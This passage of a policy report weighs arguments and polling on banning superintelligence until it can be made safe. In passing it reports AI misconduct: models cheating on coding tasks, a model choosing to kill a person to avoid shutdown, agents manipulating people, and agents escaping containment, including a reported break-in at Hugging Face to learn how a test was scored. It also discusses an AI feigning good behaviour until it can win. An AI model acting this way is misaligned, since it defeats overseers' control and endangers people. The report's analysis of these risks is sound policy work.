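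If disaster requires alignment to fail, the AI to win and society not to stop it in time, the probabilities multiply. At 80% each, the chance of disaster is about 51%. To reach 99.5%, each would have to be about 99.8%. The calculation isn't entirely fair to Yudkowsky and Soares, because the three conditions are connected. For example, a company that can't align its AI probably can't align the systems it uses as guards. The risk may also be repeated, since every company that builds a superintelligence takes it again. Still, the calculation shows how much evidence someone needs at every step to be nearly certain of disaster.

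Kraus rejects the book's confidence but does not conclude that people can relax. Kraus says that "uncertainty cuts both ways" and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high, which is close to the premise of MIRI's treaty.

### Can anything count against the theory?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the more serious charge that the book's theory makes predictions about future superintelligences but no testable ones about earlier systems, and that its supporters always find a way to fit new evidence into it. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, so they have a commercial interest in the dispute.

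In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares do list cases that they think support their view that AI has alien drives. These include models that cheated on coding tasks and models that chose to kill a person in an invented scenario to avoid being shut down. Barnett and colleagues reply that cheating and self-preservation are very human, and that such behaviour is rare anyway. Their reply is only a little reassuring, since some powerful humans have killed millions of people.

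The two sides also disagree about what good behaviour shows about an AI's aims. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its aims, because its makers trained it repeatedly until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare distrusting a friendly chatbot to distrusting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. The coworker might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe so without specific evidence. This comparison leaves out the training, and if the coworker had been under threat of dismissal for not seeming generous, the cookies would tell us less about their character.

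But good behaviour must still count as some evidence against the theory. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance of being right, and thinks the probability that AI agents would break out of a company's control by 2026 is 60% if it is right and 20% if it is wrong. Seeing a breakout should raise their confidence in the theory to 75%, and seeing none should lower it to 33%. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore claim support from the 2026 incidents only if the absence of such incidents would have counted against them.

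Those incidents were serious. Yudkowsky and colleagues report that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, and that agents manipulated people in an incident involving Anthropic in July. Agents also worked together to obtain resources and internet access, which fits the book's theory better than it fits the claim by Barnett and colleagues that models had steadily become more controllable. But nobody caught the agents plotting to kill everyone, and Barnett and colleagues had already named reward hacking, where an AI exploits loopholes to get a high score, as a plausible risk. The evidence supports the book's theory slightly more than its rival, but is far from settling the matter.

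Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster also weakens the case. Commenters on MIRI's strategy wrote that he had expected a small group to program a self-improving AI, had dismissed neural networks, and had not foreseen chatbots that mostly do what people ask. A defender replied that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the path, since scientists can forecast the climate in 2100 but not the weather in two months. A critic answered that the same scientists also forecast the climate in 2040 and 2070, and would look suspicious if they didn't. The critic is right that a good theory should usually make some predictions along the way. One such prediction came true in the coin experiment, though the result doesn't show whether the error would be lethal.

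Barnett and colleagues also reject the sharp line between "before" and "after". They expect AI systems to spend a long time in a middle range where people can observe problems and fix them. Microsoft is already in that range, since it is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI and now leads alignment research at Anthropic, says something similar in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. He thinks developers can improve safeguards "incrementally with our models".

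Yudkowsky and Soares answer that even with slow growth, there is still a point at which AI becomes able to defeat us. They imagine people trying to enslave dragons, which would wait until they were fully grown and then attack together, however long that took. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows anything about dragons. The useful part of the analogy is that a patient AI might behave well until it could win, so years of good behaviour might not reveal its aims. That possibility is hard to test, but so is the claim that gradual improvement will keep working once AI could defeat us. Even if the argument for danger is unfalsifiable, it doesn't follow that building the system is safe.

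### What readers hear

Most of these critics object to how confident Yudkowsky and Soares are in their forecast about present methods, and don't accuse them of calling alignment impossible. The disclaimer doesn't answer that objection. It does prevent anyone from refuting the book by producing one simple system that is provably safe, which is the reply that embarrassed users of the 2021 theorem.

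Some readers miss the limit to current techniques. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* describes the authors as believing that AI research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines, which will "inevitably" kill everyone. *Maschine gegen Mensch* (Linß, 2026), written for a Catholic news agency in Germany, says a hostile takeover would happen "mit Sicherheit" ("with certainty") if the authors are right. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes the sentence about current techniques in full but then refers to the outcome's "inevitability". Ethics Unwrapped, from the University of Texas, keeps the limit and explains that we don't really know how to align such systems.

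These four are too few to show how most people read the book. They do suggest that readers who overlook the limit on its claim think it claims that death is certain, not that alignment is impossible. Neither claim gives governments a reason to make a halt temporary.

The authors are partly responsible for being read as saying that alignment is impossible. The title doesn't limit the claim to current methods, and the book says that a mature AI's preferences are very unlikely to match ours "no matter how it was trained". In April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that survival was "unattainable", in a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke. But MIRI has repeated the limit in official documents. In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues expect extinction from "anything like" current methods, and list among their main points that a strong enough policy can prevent it.

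The forecast's limit to methods remotely like current ones is also vague. A company could announce a new training method and argue that the warning no longer applies. If the company then built a safe superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares could say that its method had not been remotely like current ones. They could make the forecast easier to test, and harder for a company to dismiss, by saying in advance which changes would matter.

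### Before and after a talk at Harvard

A public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 provides some direct evidence of how the argument affects an audience. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections such as whether training on human writing might make AI easier to align, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what people in the audience thought before and after.

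About 180 people came, and the researchers could match answers across both surveys for 89 of them. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose from seven probability ranges, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints.

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates the most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

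| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the talk, the groups gave similar estimates. Afterwards, people more familiar with the subject tended to give lower estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have found the counterarguments more persuasive. Another possible explanation is that people who had already heard the case had little left to learn from it. The expert result comes from only two people, so it could easily be chance.

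The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and it was already far more worried than AI researchers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers answered almost the same question, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, and gave a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%. We therefore can't infer from the Harvard result how a sceptical audience or a legislature would respond.

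The study also had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they were answering the question a second time, or because they felt a higher number was expected. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk annoyed them, the matched answers make it look more persuasive than it was. The researchers didn't survey the audience again a month later, and one of the two was the speaker.

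Most importantly for MIRI's strategy, nobody gave a milder version of the talk to a similar audience, so the survey can't show whether Soares's near-certainty persuaded people or whether a speaker who put the risk at 10% would have done just as well.

The answers to another question suggest that near-certainty may not matter much. Before Soares's talk, 93% of respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, 73% of them strongly, although on average they put the risk at only about 50%. Afterward, 96% agreed and 85% agreed strongly. But agreeing with a broad statement about priorities is much easier than supporting a worldwide ban, which the survey did not ask about.

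## The 2025 Superintelligence Statement and its condition for lifting a ban

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Tens of thousands of people have signed it. They call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would not be lifted before there is both strong public support for superintelligence and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

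In March 2023, the institute published a letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A fixed-length pause can end before anyone has learned anything. The 2025 statement instead calls for a conditional ban, which would end only when its condition is met.

### Who signed, and what they think they signed

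The statement had more than 15,000 signatures by the evening of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. The current total is unclear. In the summer of 2026, the statement's website showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's list of open letters showed 134,015. The lower figure is safer for campaigners to quote until the institute explains the difference.

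The early signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. They disagree about superintelligence. The press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Bengio on how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", which he thinks requires scientists to work out how to design AI that is incapable of harming people. The actor Stephen Fry says that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control.

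Taken literally, Fry is making the impossibility claim, and Bengio's plan depends on that claim being false. Fry's argument doesn't work as it stands, because the institute defines superintelligence by how well it performs mental tasks, which leaves open whether people could control it.

Other signatories have objections that no safety research could answer. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls it immoral as well as dangerous. The signatories also disagree about whether the statement asks for a ban. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says that experts "want to ban" superintelligence. Stuart Russell says the proposal would only require adequate safety measures and is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

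### What the condition does

A government usually has to show that a product is dangerous before banning it. Under the statement, developers would instead have to show that superintelligence is safe, and the ban would stay in place as long as nobody knew whether it was.

Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose there are ten designs for a superintelligence, eight dangerous and two safe, and tests correctly identify half of each kind but are inconclusive for the rest. If the government must prove a design dangerous to block it, it blocks four dangerous designs and allows the other four. If developers must prove a design safe before building it, they can build none of the dangerous designs, but the world also loses one of the two safe ones. That loss is worth accepting if one dangerous design could kill everyone, but not if the worst it could do is crash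 a website.

Drug companies already work under a similar rule. Roughly three-quarters of Americans want AI regulation to resemble it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). But a drug company can make a new drug and test it on volunteers before asking to sell it. The statement would prohibit development itself, so an AI company would have to argue from theory and weaker systems.

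The statement requires consensus, which is easier to reach than proof. Engineers broadly agree that modern airliners are safe, although nobody has proved that the next one won't crash. The 2021 theorem and the other results behind claim (b) therefore don't make the condition impossible to meet. For that, something much closer to claim (a) would have to be true.

The wording is strict in other ways. Scientists have to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, not just that they could. A scientist who thinks alignment is solvable but that companies are too rushed to do it properly could withhold agreement. Superintelligence must also be built "controllably", so one that looked after people perfectly but ignored their orders might be safe, yet it would not meet the condition.

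Also, the signatories ask only that nobody lift the ban before both conditions hold, and they don't promise to lift it then. The requirement for public support allows for people like Moore, who could keep opposing superintelligence even if every scientist called it safe.

This lets people who disagree about alignment support the same text. In March 2026, a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a longer list of principles that repeats the demand for scientific consensus. Its endorsers, listed alongside the institute's *New Poll* (2026), include Bengio, Yampolskiy, MIRI's Malo Bourgon, PauseAI and ControlAI. Yampolskiy could endorse it without giving up his view that nobody will ever control a superintelligence, because he expects that scientists will never reach that consensus.

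The condition also gives companies that want to build superintelligence a commercial reason to study how to align it, because that research would be their only legal way to build it eventually. They would have no such reason under a permanent ban.

### "Until it is safe" or "never"

With the statement, the institute released a poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and then rated its possible benefits and risks, including human extinction. Thirty percent thought nobody should ever develop it. A further 34% thought developers should go ahead only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe, as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve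 Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* noted. Another 16% were content with normal business processes or wanted development as fast as possible.

Campaigners usually quote the 64% total without the split. Hardin's press release describes all 64% as wanting no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, though nearly half of them had chosen "never". The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, likewise reported 64% agreement with the statement. Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race is even less precise, because it appears to count everyone except the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible", including people who were happy to leave the matter to business.

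Bryson Gillette asked the same question about expert-level AI, which would only match skilled professionals. 17% chose "never" and 40% wanted proof of safety first. For superhuman AI, the share choosing "never" was 13 points higher and the share wanting proof of safety was six points lower. People seem to lose some faith in conditions as the AI gets stronger, which helps anyone campaigning for a permanent ban.

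Later polls used different wording. The Future of Life Institute tested its own condition in February 2026. In June, the AI Policy Institute offered voters several pairs of policies (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Bryson Gillette ran another survey in September, which *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported just before the midterm elections.

| Date and sample | Position | Result |
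|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025, 2,000 adults | Superhuman AI "should never be developed" | 30% |
| Same poll | Develop it "only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe" | 34% |
| February 2026, 1,004 likely voters | Prohibit superintelligence, pending "broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably" and strong public support | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
| June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | No smarter-than-human AI until companies show that people can control it | 82% agree |
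| Same poll | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| Same poll | A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| September 2026, 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |

Only the 2025 poll separates the two groups, because someone who wants a permanent ban would probably also agree with the February question, which offered nothing stronger. The institute had also changed "will be done safely" to "can be done safely", so the 69% figure doesn't exactly measure support for the statement.

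The June results imply that at least 48% of voters both agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that people can control it and preferred safety standards to a ban. These views are compatible, because the ban they were offered would have stopped any AI stronger than today's. But the results suggest that a condition is more popular when it sounds like a safety rule than when campaigners call it a ban. If so, Russell's description of the statement would win more votes than Tegmark's.

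Other polls from September 2026 fit this reading. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Although 68% of voters backed Sanders and Casar's bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), the bill also includes a pause on other advanced AI, so support for it doesn't show how many people wanted a permanent ban.

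People who seek out the subject may be keener to stop AI development. Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reported 1,787 reader responses, with 46% wanting to stop development now and 30% wanting to delay it until there were proper safeguards. These readers chose to take part, so they don't represent the public, and those who wanted to stop now didn't necessarily want to stop permanently.

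Mousicos also reports that 61% of voters think people would keep little or no control over a superintelligence. Campaigners hardly need an impossibility proof to convince these voters that the danger is real. But a voter can expect people to lose control of whatever companies build next without believing that a controllable superintelligence is impossible.

### If nobody can ever meet the condition

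If a campaigner asks a legislator to adopt the statement and adds that no superintelligence can ever be safe, the legislator is in effect voting on a permanent ban, even though the text hasn't changed.

Some supporters would then have good reason to leave. Bengio wants scientists to find a safe route to superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, want to spread its arrival over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Kokotajlo wants the delay because it gives society more time to solve the problems. The extra time achieves much less if nobody can solve them.

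Judging roughly from the 2025 poll, a campaign for a permanent ban starts with the 30% who chose "never". To reach half the public, it would also have to keep about six in ten of those who chose the conditional answer. It might, because some of them may not care about superintelligence and may only want to be safe. If they came to believe that confirmation of safety would never arrive, they could accept a permanent ban without feeling cheated. The poll doesn't show how many people think this way and how many think like Bengio.

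The added claim also lets opponents call the condition a trick, written in bad faith by people who never expected anyone to meet it. Bengio's signature on the statement is a good answer to this, but that answer no longer holds if the campaign adopts Fry's position.

People who believe alignment is impossible can openly say, "I don't think anyone will ever meet this condition, but if I'm wrong, lift the ban." Yampolskiy held roughly this position in June 2026.

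### If someone declares it met too soon

The opposite danger is that a government lifts the ban before anyone knows how to build a safe superintelligence. The statement doesn't define "broad" or "safely", or specify who decides whether its condition has been met. In the AI Impacts survey of researchers, about 60% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI at 10% or less. A government that wanted to lift the ban could call that a broad consensus that AI is safe enough, and lift it as soon as it took effect.

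The choice of scientists also matters, because many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for companies that want to build it. A panel drawn from those companies' staff might reach agreement quickly. Americans seem to see the problem. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, respondents ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations above the companies, which came fourth. But the people who scored lowest in a quiz about AI's abilities put the companies first.

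Public support is a second safeguard, though it may weaken. In the same poll, 67% said solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. A company that credibly promised to cure cancer might win over the public long before it convinced independent scientists. But the ban would still stand as long as the government kept to both conditions.

For someone who is convinced that alignment is impossible, any decision to lift the ban would be a mistake, and a long ban gives governments many chances to make it. If the risk of such a mistake were 2% a year, the chance of at least one within 50 years would be about 64%. This is a serious reason to prefer a ban with no condition for lifting it. But a later legislature can repeal that ban too, and may be more likely to do so if the law provides no other way to end it.

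If a stricter law required 95% of researchers to agree, slightly more than 5% could keep the ban in place forever, whether or not they were right. People who believe alignment is impossible would need to persuade only that small group. A workable law would therefore have to specify who the judges are, how many of them must agree and how much risk they may accept, preferably before any company has a product waiting for approval.

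### PauseAI's version

PauseAI also wants a conditional halt, but its halt would start earlier. The statement would ban only superintelligence, leaving companies free to build anything weaker. PauseAI wants to pause the most powerful systems until people know how to build them safely. In the 2025 poll, 64% of adults supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, which is close to PauseAI's demand.

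PauseAI leaves open whether alignment is solvable, so its members can disagree about it without contradicting the group. It is stricter about lawbreaking, which is why it expelled the founders of Stop AI.

PauseAI's condition for ending the pause is less carefully chosen than the statement's. It requires "provably safe" AI, which may never arrive. PauseAI would do better to borrow the statement's standard of scientific consensus, which would still let scientists demand a proof if they thought nothing less was good enough.

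### China, and banning something that doesn't exist

Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Voters are less worried about this. In their poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

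The objection still has some appeal. In the institute's 2025 poll, 59% of respondents called competition with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI. A ban in the United States also would not stop a company in China.

One reply is that the prohibition should be international, and the statement doesn't limit it to one country. The prohibition would also leave countries free to compete in AI short of superintelligence, including AI for medicine and science. If nobody can control a superintelligence, winning the race to build one is worth much less, but this will only change a rival's behavior if the rival believes it.

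But an international ban makes it harder to settle who judges whether scientists have reached a consensus. If the United States and China each consulted their own scientists, either could announce a consensus and start building. They would need a shared panel and a way to check that neither was building in secret. In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race. The institute's director, Aguirre (2026), welcomed the calls in *Statement* but wrote that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions".

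Contrary to another objection, governments can ban something that doesn't exist. Many countries prohibit cloning a human baby, although nobody is known to have done it. There is also little point in waiting to ban superintelligence, because a law passed after people had lost control of it would come too late.

A better version of the objection is that nobody can enforce a ban without knowing exactly what it covers. The Future of Life Institute itself has used more than one definition. On the statement's website, it describes a system that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's press release requires only "most" of them. A system that beat everyone at 60% of tasks would be banned only under the press release's definition.

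A limit on training computation, like the one in MIRI's treaty, would avoid this problem. But to be safe, legislators would have to set the limit well below the level at which a superintelligence might appear, so it might cover systems only slightly stronger than today's. Such a law would resemble the ban that lost to safety standards by 66% to 21% more than the condition that 82% of voters accepted in June 2026.

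## Message tests: what has moved the public

Polls show what people already think about superintelligence, but a campaign also needs to know which messages change minds and which get people to act. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered American voters from around the start of June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but didn't rank AI that highly, which leaves about 2% who did both.

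A stronger argument that AI is deadly would do little for that quarter, who already believe it.

### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues looked for messages that would make people act, for instance by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something about as bad). On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least.

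Each message appeared in about 3,500 contests. If people had picked at random, each would have won about a quarter of them and lost about a quarter. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and existential risk came last.

According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", a claim that Ben, a communications adviser to nonprofits, has repeated on the EA Forum. In the detailed results, however, it ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

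The method also forces people to rank the messages, so a message that loses to one about jobs can still be persuasive. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, where people judged each risk separately, 66% said extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 66% said the same of "AI systems becoming impossible to control". The other four risks on the list scored between 61% and 65%. People seem to take extinction about as seriously as other dangers when they consider it alone, but to pick something else when they have to choose. Rankings are still useful to a campaign that has room for only one message, such as on a single leaflet or in one minute with a legislator.

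Three messages per theme is also very few. One of the mental health messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did badly enough to lower the whole theme's result. Without it, people picked the other two as best and worst about equally often. Better-written messages might have improved the result for existential risk too, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than how they presented it.

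Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about extinction do badly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI.

The third explanation does fit a result from *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,200 Americans and asked when an AI company should face major fines or penalties. Seventy percent of voters supported penalties if the company's AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% supported them if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. So loss of control worried people about as much as harm to a child when it involved something as familiar as a power cut. However, fining a company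 after a disaster is a much smaller step than a halt.

Campaigners can probably talk about AI's existential risk without distracting people from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 people that support this. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with jobs and children, then using the public pressure to win laws that also reduce catastrophic risks, such as independent audits and safety tests before release. They admit that the effort could stall after winning only something like age limits for chatbots.

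That seems even more likely when the aim is a halt. Someone who is angry about losing a job to today's AI may want compensation or retraining, and a ban on superintelligence provides neither. At some point the campaigner has to explain why superintelligence itself is dangerous, and must then choose again between "never" and "not yet".

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped the environment meant to isolate them during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. METR found that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test, not to hurt anyone.

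The incident became public while Engagious, a research firm, was testing scripts about AI risk. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show their moment-to-moment reactions.

In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script used warnings from the AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced these warnings with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the new passage had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that catastrophic risks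 no longer sounded like fearmongering.

We can't tell how large the effect was, because Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their scores. The second script also included an open admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Either change might have helped, but participants' comments about the break-in make it likely that the story itself accounted for much of the effect.

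The story directly supports the unreadiness claim, that "nobody knows how to control these systems," because one of the leading AI companies could not contain its own agents. It doesn't show that nobody ever will, so a campaigner who says that has to add a theorem or an expert's opinion. An appeal to well-known names had just failed with conservatives.

The impossibility claim also fits badly with what these groups wanted. Engagious tested six policies, including a "kill switch" for turning AI off in a crisis, and first-round participants supported the policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Telling this audience that control is impossible implies that the kill switch they like won't work on a superintelligence. That may be true, but it makes the conversation harder. None of the six policies was a halt, so the tests don't show whether the break-in made people want one.

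Some conservative men worried that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked. Most of them supported a binding international agreement.

### What happens when people hear the other side

Opponents reply in a real campaign, but few message tests include a reply. The best-known result on how replies change a message's effect comes from a very small part of a larger study.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four polls of about 570 Americans in total. Before and after reading one of eleven arguments, participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless. One of the eleven, that AI might contribute a lot to music production, was a dummy.

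The first poll surprised its authors. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 didn't change it. Many who lowered it had called the argument fairly compelling. If people who changed their minds were equally likely to go up or down, a split this uneven would happen about once in 80 polls. AI Impacts eventually blamed the drop on the counterarguments listed under each argument. When it removed them in two later rounds, estimates rose overall.

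The larger of those rounds had 500 people and no counterarguments. About 100 people (20%) raised their estimate, 75 (15%) lowered it and the other 65% didn't change it, for an average increase of about 1.3%. Chance alone could produce a gap that large between the numbers who raised and lowered their estimates about once in 15 tries. So a short argument without a reply barely changed people's estimates. A short argument with a reply may have lowered them, which is more worrying for campaigners, but that finding rests on only 40 people. AI Impacts calls the whole project "small and scrappy".

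A reader suggested following each counterargument with a response. Something like this happened at the Harvard event, where the audience heard objections along with Soares's answers and became more worried on average. Campaigners can prepare replies to rebuttals they expect, and this is easier for the unreadiness claim because an opponent can refute it only by showing that somebody's methods work.

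AI Impacts also compared the arguments with one another, although only about 45 people read each one. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people with bad aims, catastrophic tools and the speed of change, raised estimates most. Arguments about dangerous new agents came next. An argument about AI systems being black boxes, perhaps the closest of the eleven to the unreadiness claim, was among the weakest, and the argument that experts take the danger seriously was the weakest.

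That last result may be due to the wording. The text gave 5% as an example of an expert's estimate of the probability of extinction, but participants' own estimates averaged 24%, so some may have lowered theirs to be closer to the experts'. Campaigners who quote experts should check that the experts are more worried than the audience.

People rated the dummy argument about music the third most compelling of the eleven, even though it was one of the worst at raising estimates. People are not very good at reporting what changes their minds, which is a problem for any test that relies on asking them which message they find compelling, including the one by Trippenbach and colleagues.

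### Does a message need hope?

A common worry about the impossibility claim is that people who hear it will despair and do nothing. The most relevant experiment comes from Johanna's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The "fear" article described only the dangers, the "hope" article emphasised promising ways to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

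The fear article raised people's sense of danger most. Of those who read it, 9% called the risk to humanity's existence extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. Readers found it less credible, which limited its effect.

Johanna then asked about a six-month pause on certain AI development and a federal AI regulator like the one that approves drugs. The fear article increased support for the pause most, and people who felt more hopeful were less likely to support it. All three articles increased support for the regulator. The hope article did so slightly more than the others, partly because its readers had more confidence that regulation would work, but the differences between the articles were too small to rule out chance.

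These results suggest that people who hope researchers are solving the problem may see less need to stop, while people who hope a law would work have more reason to support one. Claiming that alignment is impossible removes the first hope but not the second, provided the speaker also explains how governments could enforce a halt. "Nobody can control it, so don't build it" leaves people something to do, unlike "Nobody can control it and nobody can stop it." Research on climate change suggests a similar distinction, since fear tends to go with more support for climate policies and dread with less, though this is only a correlation.

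The experiment tested something quite different from this report's question. None of the articles argued that alignment is impossible, and a six-month pause is much easier to accept than a permanent ban. Johanna also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She used only one article for each emotion, so something other than the emotion could explain an article's effect.

A pessimistic message could also affect what people think of safety research. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, questioned 97 Americans before and after they read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, the readers had a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The answers about testing were about 37 times as likely if confidence had changed as if it hadn't.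 It was unclear whether readers became more worried about losing control of AI.

Less confidence in testing could lead people to demand better research or to conclude that research is a waste of money. Hou and colleagues didn't ask which. They also asked different questions about testing before and after, so some of the change may come from the questions.

The main experiment, with 718 other people, compared texts that described AI systems in human terms with texts that avoided doing so. This wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. Campaigners can probably worry less about phrasing, but the result may not apply to the choice between saying that alignment can never be solved and saying that it has not yet been solved, because those claims differ in substance as well as style.

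### Certainty and trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that admitting uncertainty about a number only slightly reduced people's trust in the number and its source. In five experiments, 5,780 people read facts such as unemployment figures with or without a statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but trust fell mainly among those who read a vague verbal statement that the figure was uncertain. A numerical range reduced trust less.

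This is somewhat reassuring for a campaigner who gives a range of expert estimates of the danger. It applies less to the claim that "nobody yet knows how", which expresses uncertainty in words and is about whether anyone will solve a problem, not the size of a known quantity. That claim also doesn't have to sound uncertain. A speaker can say with complete confidence that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence today, and be uncertain only about the future.

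Confidence hurts a speaker's credibility when the speaker turns out to be wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, asked people to judge witnesses in a mock trial. At first, people found a witness who was confident about everything more credible than one who admitted being unsure of a detail. After learning that both witnesses were wrong about that detail, they found the one who had admitted doubt more credible.

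The mock-jury experiment suggests that a campaign saying AI can never be aligned may win support at first and lose it later. However, a court can establish that a witness got a detail wrong, while nobody is about to establish that a superintelligence can be controlled. Opponents are more likely to find a flaw in one argument for impossibility, as critics of the 2021 theorem did. The audience then has to decide whether the speaker was wrong about the danger or only about the proof. Voters may also forgive a mistake by their own side, whereas mock jurors have no political loyalties. The experiment therefore gives a reason to expect some loss of credibility but no way to estimate how much.

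### A break-even sum

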